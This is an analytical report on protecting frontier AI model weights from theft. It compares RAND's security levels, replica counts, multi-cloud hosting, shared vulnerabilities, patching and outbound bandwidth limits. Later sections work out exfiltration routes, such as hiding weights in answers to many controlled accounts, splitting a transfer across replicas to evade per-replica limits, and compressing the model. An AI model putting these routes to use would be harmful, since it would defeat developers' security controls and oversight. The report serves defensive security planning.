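|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly in a cloud provider's datacentres | Staff are trusted to keep sensitive data on company systems |
| SL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops | The developer blocks unauthorised copies or regularly searches for them |
| SL3 | In a small number of centrally managed locations | Several people approve each full copy, and at most 20 people can make one |
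| SL4 | In protected set-ups physically separate from other systems | As SL3, with no access for third parties |
| SL5 | On a completely isolated network, or inside special tamper-proof hardware | As SL4, and the special hardware cannot output the weights |

The largest change for copies comes at SL2. Researchers may still copy the weights for their own work, but every copy has to meet the same requirements, including encryption and a log of who used it. A security team can't restrict access to a copy it doesn't know about. RAND calls it critical to bring all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on it.

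At SL3, researchers can no longer make their own copies of the weights. The developer may keep separate copies for training, research and production, but any other full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Outside an isolated network, even authorised staff can't read the weights directly. They work through software that makes copying difficult, for instance by limiting how much data comes out.

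RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, so that anyone who opens it sets off an alarm. The decoy is meant to catch attackers who look for neglected copies, but RAND notes that many experts think decoys are ineffective.

Under SL5, RAND treats weights in production differently from other weights. It expects training, and any research that needs direct access to the weights, to take place on a network with no connection to the outside world. Models that answer users' requests can't run on an isolated network, so RAND proposes putting them in tamper-proof modules that run the model without releasing the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such module.

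One SL5 rule is in tension with keeping few copies. RAND wants no way to recover a lost encryption key, because an attacker could also use the recovery system. A developer with a single stored copy would therefore lose the model for good if it lost the key, which is a reason to keep a second copy under a different key.

### Why approved replicas get through

None of these levels limits how many replicas a developer may run. RAND gives "duplicating a production model" and setting up a new datacentre as examples of copying that SL3 allows with approval. SL4 allows several protected set-ups, each with its own copy, and a set-up can range from a single device to a whole datacentre. RAND says that serving a model at SL5 would take many of the tamper-proof modules.

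A "small number of centrally managed locations" therefore has more to do with how the developer organises its copies than with how many exist. A datacentre with 1,000 replicas could count as one location if a single team controls them all and nobody can copy the weights out of it, but even one checkpoint on a researcher's old server would break the rule.

Another replica of the weights adds little risk if an attacker has to pass the same controls to reach it, as with the databases behind shared defences. A forgotten copy is dangerous because it is usually stored elsewhere, less well defended and unmonitored.

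The approval rule is harder to apply to a fleet that grows and shrinks with demand, because a senior executive can't approve each replica if replicas start and stop every hour. RAND's wording allows an approval to cover a number of copies fixed in advance, so the developer could approve a maximum for each site and let software start replicas up to that limit. But automatic copying would then be part of the attack surface, because an attacker who controlled that software could order a replica on a machine of their choice. RAND similarly leaves open whether one of its tamper-proof modules should be allowed to copy weights to another so that a service can expand quickly.

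RAND's approach to attack surface is also stricter than counting replicas. It describes aggressive reduction of the attack surface as the main theme of SL3 and quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". By that standard, every running replica matters, even an approved one, because it runs code that can read the weights. RAND recommends keeping that code small and simple on every machine, which reduces what an attacker can exploit without reducing the number of machines.

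### How many people need access

Anyone who can read the full weights can make a copy the developer doesn't know about. An intruder who takes over that person's account can do the same. RAND therefore limits how many people have access to the weights, as well as how many places hold them. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies.

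The experts disagreed strongly about numbers like these. Some said that weights can't be secure unless the developer cuts the number of people with access to perhaps the low tens. Others said that such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile.

The first group worries because the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who have access to the weights. If each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking the weights or letting someone else take them, the yearly chance of at least one leak is about 2 per cent with 20 people and 63 per cent with 1,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and careful vetting could make it much lower, but the chance of a leak would still grow with the number of people.

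The second group can argue that restricting access to the weights would hinder research. Engineers often need to look inside a model to find out why it fails, and interpretability researchers study the weights and internal activity to work out how a model reaches its answers. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability, give users full access to the weights and so meet none of its SL3 options. A developer would have to rebuild those tools, move the work to an isolated room or do less of it. Security reviews would also slow changes to any code that touches the weights.

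RAND's compromise is to let people use the weights without being able to copy them. If the restricted interfaces work well, a developer can have 100 researchers but only 20 people who can make a copy. The disagreement then becomes an engineering question of whether restricted tools can support most of the research. RAND's experts agreed much more about SL1 and SL2 than about the higher levels, and the most disputed measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most.

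A developer can keep its weights on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories and so can't be confined in the same way. Someone who obtains a copy of the weights can learn some of the techniques that went into them, even if the developer protects those techniques elsewhere.

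### Whether several clouds fit the rules

Serving a model through a commercial cloud is compatible with SL1 and SL2. RAND says that keeping weights in a standard cloud provider's datacentre satisfies the SL2 requirement for guarded buildings. Smaller companies in particular are probably safer relying on a large provider's security than building their own.

The conflict begins at SL3, where the weights must be on machines that no other organisation shares and, if they are in a cloud, on a network dedicated to sensitive data. RAND gives AWS GovCloud, not the standard AWS cloud, as an example of such a network. The GovCloud Regions that received Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026 are therefore additional sites, but of the kind RAND prefers. Counting sites would not distinguish them from ordinary commercial Regions.

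SL3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. Keeping the weights in Bedrock accounts run by Amazon's staff would be hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that rule. A looser reading is possible, because SL3 elsewhere allows suppliers with security matching the developer's, even if their employees could access the weights. Amazon might well meet that condition. But the developer would be relying on Amazon's controls, and any Amazon staff able to copy the weights would count toward the limit of 20 people with that ability.

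The SL4 requirements are more explicit. Third parties may never have access to the weights or the protected set-up, and a cloud service is not secure enough unless the developer's hardware has at least its own room. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these requirements, though a more specialised service might.

The number of clouds that hold the weights matters more than the number of replicas in each, because every additional cloud brings another set of administrators and another company whose security the developer has to check. A developer could follow RAND's advice without giving up sales by letting customers order through several clouds while handling the requests on systems it runs itself, as Microsoft's "Hosted on Anthropic" label suggests is the case for Fable 5.2. It would lose some of the capacity and resilience that partners' datacentres provide.

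### Hardened sites for a few copies

In 2024 RAND observed that developers' safety frameworks tied stronger models to stronger security but did not yet include concrete plans for the security measures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a much more detailed proposal. It is a preliminary draft published for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the proposal, but this doesn't mean that they or their companies endorse it.

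The draft puts a developer's most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", which are isolated networks for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must be in a single building. A developer may have several enclaves in different places but may not connect them directly by network. Large transfers between enclaves, including transfers of weights, must be made on encrypted physical media, much as OpenAI's staff carried o3 to Los Alamos in locked briefcases.

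Thiergart and colleagues set no maximum number of enclaves, but their requirements would keep the number low. The building needs radio shielding and double-door entrances that let people through one at a time. Nobody may be in the protected area alone, and any operation on the weights needs two people to authorise it, including one with the highest clearance. A developer would have to staff and maintain all this at every site.

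The single-building rule may also make training harder. Developers that spread one training run over several datacentres have to exchange large amounts of data between them throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may be infeasible under their rules, and suggest a speculative alternative in which sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. They list the security of long-distance links as an open question and invite evidence that could change the requirement.

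The draft describes a network with no publicly accessible parts, so it doesn't apply to ordinary public services. Its main use case is a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get more value from using a model for internal research than from selling access to it. If so, customer demand no longer determines how many copies of its best model the company needs, and it can keep them in a few buildings.

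In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not currently possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running trained models and says that developers could build them now with proven technology. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit wider use, so it recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

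Mass-market services still lack a tamper-proof module. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked developing one as the eighth most important task in AI security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

Government guidance is moving in the same direction, with a focus on individual datacentres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert on the law firm Wiley's website (2026), describes a NIST draft that analyses threats and security gaps in purpose-built infrastructure for training and running AI models. Such guidance can make each site more secure, but how many sites should hold a given model is a separate question.

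One objection to having few sites is that each becomes a more attractive target. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the datacentres that train frontier models as an "unprecedented concentration of value", because they hold weights, algorithms and training data together. This is a weak reason to add sites if the aim is to keep a single model secret, since a full copy is worth the same to a thief however many others exist. The objection is much stronger for sabotage, because an attacker who wants to stop a developer's work has fewer buildings to disable.

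A model is harder to protect when its developer also wants to sell it, as with the one underlying both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. If a company kept the weights in two hardened enclaves but served identical weights from commercial clouds, a thief would target the clouds. The enclaves would protect the model only until its public release, or for as long as the public version was different enough to be much less useful to a thief.

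## The view that identical copies share one risk

In a commercial cloud, hundreds of replicas may run exactly the same software. An exploit (a working method of using a flaw) for one replica will work on the others too. An attacker without an exploit is no better off with a thousand identical targets than with one. A thief needs to break into only one server to get the weights, and counting servers therefore overstates how much each one adds to the chance of that first break-in.

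This argument began as a warning in research on fault tolerance, the study of systems that keep working when some of their parts fail. In *How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?*, Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues (2006) discuss services designed to survive the capture of some of their servers. They write that if the servers are identical, an attack that works against one works against all, and the spares give no protection. In *Redundancy-Based Intrusion Tolerance Approaches Moving from Classical Fault Tolerance Methods*, Di Giandomenico, Masetti and Chiaradonna (2022) add that whoever breaks into one replica has learned how to break into the rest. For secrecy, the same fact is reassuring, because the second break-in only gives the thief another copy of the same weights.

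### What a second target offers

A break-in probability can describe two kinds of uncertainty. One is luck, since an administrator at one site may fall for a fake email that a colleague at another site would ignore. The other is doubt about a fact that is the same at every site, such as whether the serving software has a flaw that the attacker has found. A second server gives the attacker another chance to get lucky, but it doesn't affect whether the attacker has found such a flaw.

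Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, write that if a program fails once on a particular input, it will fail every time the same conditions recur, until somebody fixes the flaw. They still defend using probabilities, because the owner of a system can't know which flaws it has or when an attacker will find one.

Their example is the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's domain name system. Attacking all 13 buildings would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one, and the same is true of guessing 13 well-chosen passwords. But if all the servers have the same back door, capturing 13 takes hardly more effort than capturing one. Littlewood and Strigini also consider an attacker who can subvert the whole set by corrupting a single server. The servers then form a series system, in which the failure of one part is a failure of the whole. Copies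 of model weights are a series system with respect to theft, because a thief needs only one copy.

Littlewood and Strigini call claims of independence "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct". If two programs each fail once in 1,000 uses, independence would mean they fail together once in a million uses. In experiments, programs written to do the same job failed together much more often than that, although using several was still, on average, a good deal more reliable than using one.

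### Separate risks, shared risks and a mixture

Let p be the attacker's chance of breaking into one replica and n the number of replicas. The weights stay secret only if the attacker fails on every replica, so if the attempts are independent, the chance of theft is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The 2017 study of redundant servers, which assumed this independence, implies p = 0.39 for a patched web server. With two such replicas, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.61² = 0.628.

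A shared vulnerability is a weakness present in every replica, so one exploit works on all of them. If it is the only way in, the chance of theft stays at 0.39 however many replicas there are.

Littlewood and Strigini give an equation for two systems that covers the cases in between. They apply it to two intrusion detectors that may both miss an attack, but it applies equally well to two replicas that the same attack may compromise. The chance that both are compromised is p² plus the covariance, which measures how far the same attacks work on both. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore 2p − p² minus the covariance. A covariance of zero gives 0.628 again. If the replicas have exactly the same flaw, the covariance is p(1 − p) = 0.238 and the result is 0.39. For a given p, the chance of theft therefore decreases as the replicas' weaknesses become more alike.

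Real fleets probably face both kinds of risk. Let c be the chance that the attacker exploits a vulnerability shared by every replica. Let q be the chance of breaking into a given replica in a way that doesn't work on the others, such as by bribing its technician. With n replicas, the chance of theft is then 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The table uses assumed yearly values of c = 0.01 and q = 0.0001. For comparison, it also gives the results if the whole risk to one replica, 0.0101, were shared by all replicas or separate for each.

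| Replicas | All risk shared | Mixture | All risk separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.0101 | 0.0110 | 0.0965 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0199 | 0.638 |
| 1,000 | 0.0101 | 0.104 | over 0.999 |

With ten replicas, the mixture gives a risk only about 9 per cent higher than that of a single replica, while treating all the risk as separate gives one more than nine times as high. With a thousand replicas, most of the risk comes from q, even though q is a hundredth of c. The shared risk and the combined per-copy risk are equal when n is about c ÷ q, which here is 100 replicas.

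The best defence changes at about the same point. With ten replicas, making shared vulnerabilities ten times less likely cuts the chance of theft from 0.0110 to 0.0020, while making each replica's own weaknesses ten times less likely cuts it only to 0.0101. With a thousand replicas, the chance of theft is 0.096 after the first change and 0.020 after the second, so the developer gains much more from reducing the weaknesses of individual replicas.

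The view that identical copies share one risk is therefore right about small fleets, but it holds for large ones only if q is tiny. A fleet of 12,500 replicas, the largest in the earlier estimate, would face a 72 per cent chance of theft with these inputs. The shared risk would be the larger part only if q were below about one in 1.25 million. Developers don't publish either number.

The formula also shows how many copies a developer might keep if user demand didn't matter. Gashi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Diversity for Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, note that some number of redundant channels minimises total risk. Suppose each stored copy of the weights also has an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction. A second copy cuts the chance of losing the model from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent and adds about 0.01 percentage points to the chance of theft. A third copy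 reduces the chance of loss by almost exactly as much as it increases the chance of theft, so if theft and loss were equally bad, the developer would stop at two or three copies.

### An attacker with limited time

The formula for separate risks is right only if the attacker can make a full attempt on every replica. Attackers have limited staff and time, so effort spent on one replica isn't available for another.

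Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, analysed a motor controller that sends sensor readings over three encrypted channels. The attacker records messages and tries keys at random. Searching 30 per cent of the possible keys for one channel gives a 30 per cent chance of success. Three channels with different keys leave the attacker's chance at 30 per cent, because the attacker does best by working on one channel until its key is found. Dividing the same effort equally among the three gives a chance of 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent.

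On these assumptions, a thousand separately locked copies are no easier to steal from than one. But the result depends on the chance of success rising in proportion to effort, which is true of searching for a key but probably not of hacking in general. An attacker who spends a week on each of ten sites may find an obvious mistake at one of them, while an attacker who spends ten weeks on a single well-run site may find nothing. The best-funded state agencies on RAND's scale, with a thousand people and several years, could also try many sites at once.

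### Diversity between copies

The usual remedy for shared vulnerabilities is diversity, or making the redundant parts deliberately different. Diversity helps a service survive because one exploit no longer stops every part, but it can make the weights easier to steal because the thief can choose the weakest design.

Gashi and colleagues worked out the trade-off for their controller. Suppose five encryption products are on the market and one has a fatal flaw that the attacker knows about but the designer doesn't. If the designer picks one product at random for all three channels, the chance of a leak is 20 per cent. If the designer picks three different products, it rises to 60 per cent because the flawed one is more likely to be included. But the controller acts on the majority of its channels, so an attacker must compromise two of them to take control of the motor. Using three different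 products reduces the risk of such a takeover from 20 per cent to zero.

The same reasoning applies to replicas of a model, even though they don't vote. Suppose a fleet uses three unrelated designs instead of one, each with a small chance f of a fatal flaw. The chance that flaws stop the whole service falls from f to f³, a drop of almost f. The chance of theft rises from f to 1 − (1 − f)³, or nearly 3f, an increase of about 2f. Diversity therefore reduces the total expected loss only if a complete outage would do more than twice as much damage as a theft. Gashi and colleagues reach the same threshold for their controller when flaws are rare, but their threshold rises to eight if three of the seven available products are flawed. Few developers would think a temporary outage twice as bad as the permanent loss of a model's secrecy.

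Developers have other reasons for using different hardware, chiefly that they need every chip they can get. A model served on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips needs different low-level software for each. If each version has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is just under 3 per cent. If engineers rush one version and its chance is 5 per cent, the total is 6.9 per cent, even if only a few replicas run that version. The shared term therefore depends on the number of designs, not on how many replicas use each one.

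Different products can also contain the same flaw. The Hacker News (2025) reported critical vulnerabilities in AI inference engines, the programs that run trained models. The affected engines included software from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft and the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. The vulnerabilities shared a cause, which spread as programmers reused code. According to Oligo Security, which found the problem, the affected software accepted data over the network and unpacked it with pickle, a Python tool that can run any code hidden in the data. An operator who had divided a fleet between two of these engines could have had the same vulnerability in both halves.

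Spreading replicas over several clouds may not remove shared vulnerabilities either. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which many cloud providers use to run AI services. A container isolates a program from others on the same machine, but the flaw let a malicious container take full control of that machine. These reports don't establish that any frontier developer ran the vulnerable software, but they suggest that three software stacks with shared code have fewer distinct flaws in total than three unrelated stacks would. Having fewer flaws helps keep the weights secret, but sharing them hurts a service that relies on one stack surviving when another fails.

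The same conflict arises over staff. Obelheiro and colleagues recommend giving servers to different administrators, so that an intruder who deceives one can't capture them all. But each added team gives a thief of weights more people to deceive. Di Giandomenico and colleagues accept that redundancy raises the risk to confidentiality, and that spreading data and code across datacentres may raise it further.

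Diversity helps secrecy when an attacker has to defeat several defences to reach the same copy. If two layers of protection each let through 10 per cent of attacks, together they let through 10 per cent if they are identical and 1 per cent if they are independent. Two layers chosen so that each stops what the other misses could in principle let through nothing. Gashi and colleagues give a similar result for keys. An attacker who needs two different keys, and accepts a 20 per cent chance of getting both, must put in more than three times the effort that one key would take. A developer concerned about theft would therefore do better to vary the defences around each copy than to vary the copies.

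### Same software, different machines

But machines with identical software can still differ in ways that matter to a thief. Di Giandomenico and colleagues list three origins of common vulnerabilities: the software and hardware, the location, and the way the machines are administered. Two replicas of a model may have identical software and hardware but differ in location and administration.

One site may have careless guards or a technician whose debts make them easier to bribe. Attacks on rented hardware through physical access or another customer's machine depend on who else can reach a particular server. Configuration also varies, and a mistake like the overly broad access token behind Microsoft's 2023 data exposure lets an attacker in without any software flaw.

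Large operators reduce such differences by setting up every machine automatically from one template. This lowers q, but a mistake in the template appears on every machine and so adds to c. Physical access and staff are harder to standardise. Replicas in the same building also share many of these risks, so ten replicas behind the same guards don't give a thief ten separate chances. Applying much of q to each site rather than to each replica would be more realistic.

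Patches create another difference. Before a patch exists, the whole fleet shares any flaw in the serving software. Once the operator has installed the patch, the flaw remains only on machines that missed it. If each replica has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing an update, the chance that at least one remains vulnerable is 1 per cent with ten replicas and 63 per cent with a thousand. Patching replaces a large shared risk with a small risk on each machine, so the chance that at least one machine is vulnerable again depends on how many there are.

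### AI-found flaws and the pace of patching

Both kinds of risk changed in 2026, as AI made software flaws much easier to find. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google's threat analysts counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August. By the end of August, they had seen attackers exploit 141 vulnerabilities, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The same analysts found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the machine over a network, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*. Such a flaw in serving software could give an outside attacker access to every replica.

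More known flaws don't necessarily mean a higher c, because defenders use AI too and can fix what they find. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported figures from the security firm VulnCheck for the first half of the year. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that, for now, frontier models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

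That is decent evidence about ordinary software, but weaker about model weights. Public catalogues can't include exploits that state agencies have found and kept secret, and those agencies are the attackers developers most need to worry about. Serving software that a developer writes for its own use may never appear in a catalogue.

The evidence that defenders have less time is stronger. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Some attackers are far quicker. Greig describes a flaw that an AI agent found in BeyondTrust software. One group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week.

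Attackers can use AI to compare the patched and unpatched versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed. They may not need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a blogger whose AI agents started from a rough idea of a flaw and found it well before the public fix.

Operators have responded by patching faster. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that a growing number of officials and lawmakers thought the rush to patch had contributed. They had seen no evidence of cyberattacks, or of attackers taking advantage of the time patching takes.

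The link is clearest for the NSA. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems failed to restart after the resulting patches. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. The link is less certain in the other cases. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed an outage affecting email and its AI assistant, Copilot, on a server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. Microsoft didn't say what the fix was for.

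A faulty patch is also a shared risk, since it can stop every identical replica at once. Operators therefore usually update a few machines first and wait to see whether they fail. This protects availability but leaves the weights exposed for longer, because a thief needs only one unpatched machine. If 90 per cent of a fleet has the patch and a gateway sends each request to a random replica, an attacker who sends 44 malicious requests has a 99 per cent chance of reaching an unpatched replica at least once.

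Faster patching therefore shortens the time during which the whole fleet is vulnerable, but it does little to keep the weights secret until the last replica is patched. An operator with many replicas can shorten the wait by removing the weights from every machine that hasn't been updated and serving fewer users until the patch has proved safe.

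## The view that the way out matters more than the number of copies

A thief who breaks into a server that holds model weights still has to get them out. This is easy for most stolen data, because a list of customers or passwords takes minutes to send. The weights of a frontier model take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more, so moving them may be the hardest part of the theft. On this view, developers should worry less about how many copies they have and more about exfiltration (moving stolen data out of the network).

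The attack graphs in the studies of redundant servers end before the attacker gets any data out. In the 2017 study, for example, the attack succeeds as soon as the attacker controls the database. An analyst can add the missing step by multiplying the chance of reaching the weights by the chance of then getting them out. In the earlier example with a gateway and a workstation, the attacker reached the weights with probability 0.084. If one in ten of those attackers could get them out unnoticed, the chance of theft would be 0.0084.

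In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) name two advantages for the defender: weights are large, and the normal traffic of a machine that serves a language model is predictable because it is mostly text. The attacker's main advantage is that customers expect to make a huge number of requests, so the developer can't block all outgoing traffic.

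The speed of a theft also matters. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts that finish before people can respond, those that take days or weeks, and those that take months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value. An output limit caps the rate at which data may leave the systems that hold the weights. It is meant to slow a theft enough for the developer to stop it or for the model to become outdated.

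### RAND's limits and their arithmetic

RAND recommends output limits at two of its security levels. At SL3, they are one option for researchers who run their own code on the weights. Under this option, the server's total output must stay small, for example below 1 per cent of the weights' size per year.

RAND's example is a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 per cent of a 1-terabyte model, so copying out the full model would take 285 years. RAND also says that researchers could read no more than about 100 bits a second, but it seems to have meant bytes, since the limit works out at 111 bytes, or 889 bits, a second.

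In a second, much looser example, each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. A single account would need 83 years to take out the 1-terabyte model, so the quota would stop one dishonest researcher. But an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 per cent of the model and far above the 1 per cent that RAND suggests.

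RAND also warns that a thief may not need the whole file. A model often still works well with only 4 bits per weight, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its actual size. On that assumption, a thief could use the 50 accounts to steal a 1-terabyte model in two months.

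At SL4 the limit covers everything that leaves a protected set-up, including answers to customers. Hardware has to enforce it, for instance through cables with limited bandwidth, because an intruder might control the software. RAND suggests a yearly limit of about 5 per cent of the size of the weights but says that setting it accurately needs more research. The limit seems to apply to each protected set-up separately. If so, a developer with twenty of them could lose a full copy in a year without any set-up exceeding its limit.

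### What a limit costs

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would hardly interfere with legitimate work. Others said they don't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

Both sides could be right about different kinds of output. A researcher who needs only test scores from a model would rarely reach 400 kilobytes an hour, but one who saves the model's internal activity for later study could use up the allowance almost at once.

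Customers need far more output than these limits allow. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A replica limited to 400 kilobytes an hour could serve only 320 such users. A protected set-up limited to 5 per cent of a 1-terabyte model per year could serve about 4,600. Brown and colleagues also assume 100 million daily users, who would together receive 3 terabytes of text a day, three times the size of the model.

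RAND's lower limits are therefore plausible for staff but not for a popular public service. A developer can still limit customer traffic to just above its normal level, which would stop a thief from sending the weights out at the full speed of the network. Brown and colleagues mention a proposal to compress the model's answers before sending them, so that the developer could serve the same number of users under a tighter limit.

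### Which developers limit outgoing data

In May 2025, Anthropic said it had "preliminary" controls on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its model weights. It considered these controls more experimental than its other new security measures, and its description gives no rate. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the public announcement, says the company expects the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, even after compromising its systems in other ways. Setting up the controls had already helped by forcing the company to find out how data was leaving its network.

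The limits were still in place in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document. They are among ten listed controls, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits cover every cloud that runs its models. According to the same summary, Anthropic is also concerned that its attack surface grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is not equally mature.

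OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes a different control, which blocks outgoing connections from the company's research systems unless the destination is on an approved list. This restricts where data can go but not how much can leave. It would stop a thief from uploading weights to an unknown server, but a public service must have an approved route to its customers, who could include the thief.

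### Leaving through many replicas at once

Breaking into a second identical replica normally gains the thief nothing, but it helps if each replica has its own output limit, because the thief can then send a different part of the model out through each one. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights.

If a thief controls n replicas and each may send data at rate r, stealing weights of size S takes time S ÷ (n × r). The table applies RAND's rate of 400 kilobytes an hour to each replica. RAND proposed that rate for staff access, not for serving customers, so the results are only illustrative.

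| Replicas the thief controls | Time to take 1,000 GB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 years | 29 years |
| 160 | 1.8 years | 65 days |
| 1,000 | 104 days | 10 days |
| 12,500 | 8 days | 20 hours |

A limit that looks unreasonably strict for one machine is thus fairly weak for a large fleet. The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that the effective size is ten times smaller. Even 104 days may be fast enough for a thief, but Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. If each had new weights, a thief still collecting parts when the model changed could end up with pieces of two different models.

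A single limit on the whole fleet removes the effect of replication. If all the replicas together may send data at a rate of only R, the theft takes S ÷ R, however many replicas there are. At 400 kilobytes an hour for the entire fleet, it again takes 285 years.

Enforcing such a limit is harder than setting it. Sites have separate connections to the internet, so the developer would have to divide the total among them and reduce every site's share when it opened a new one. Demand also moves between sites during the day, so each site's share would have to be larger than its average requirement. If every share were twice that average, a thief who controlled all the sites could send twice the intended total. On Bedrock, the developer would also have to rely on Amazon to apply the limit.

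The fleet's total outbound limit must be large enough to serve its customers. A fleet that sends out 3 terabytes of text a day has enough capacity to send out a 1-terabyte model in eight hours. Removing half the replicas wouldn't change this, because the rest would have to send twice as much to serve the same users. Adding replicas increases the total outbound capacity only if their separate limits add up to more than the service needs, for instance because every new machine comes with a standard allowance.

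Limits on customer accounts have the same weakness. RAND suggests capping how fast each account can use the model and says that even at 100 tokens a second, stealing all the weights would probably take months. That estimate is cautious for a single account, which would need 79 years to receive 1 terabyte if a token takes up about 4 bytes. But 200,000 accounts at that rate could receive it in three and a half hours, which is why RAND also wants developers to look for unusual patterns across all users as well as within each account.

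Using more replicas to take the weights out faster doesn't always make the thief safer. At 400 kilobytes an hour each, one replica would need about 104,000 days to send 1 terabyte, and a thousand replicas would need about 104 days. If monitoring has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of catching each replica that is sending stolen data, independently of the others, the thief has a 35 per cent chance of escaping notice in both cases. Using more replicas helps if the risk of detection depends on how long the theft lasts rather than how many machines take part, or if the thief can finish before anyone responds to an alarm.

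### How small a stolen copy can be

Brown and colleagues studied how much an attacker could gain by shrinking the weights before sending them. In their threat model, the attacker can read the unencrypted weights and already controls a server that answers users, but has no physical access. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the stolen data in ordinary answers to accounts under its control.

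Their main example is a model about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters that take up 3.6 terabytes. They assume the thief has 200,000 accounts, a tenth of the output to those accounts can carry stolen data, and the defender has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day. They also assume the thief can make the model 32 times smaller. The table gives the results of their formula with these inputs.

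| Daily output to each account | Days, full size | Chance of success | Days, 32 times smaller | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 | 0.2% | 188 | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 | 89% | 3.7 | 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 | 99.4% | 0.2 | Over 99.9% |

The kind of output affects the speed of the theft more than compression does. Adding one image a day makes the theft 51 times faster, while compression makes it 32 times faster. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a language model's weights on separate machines from those that produce images or speech, so that only text has to leave the machines holding the weights.

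These figures assume that every answer to the thief's accounts comes from a replica the thief controls. If the thief has instead broken into one replica out of a thousand, and a gateway distributes requests at random, the thief can use only a thousandth of the answers. Sending out even the compressed model as text would then take more than 500 years. The attack becomes practical with an exploit that works on the whole fleet.

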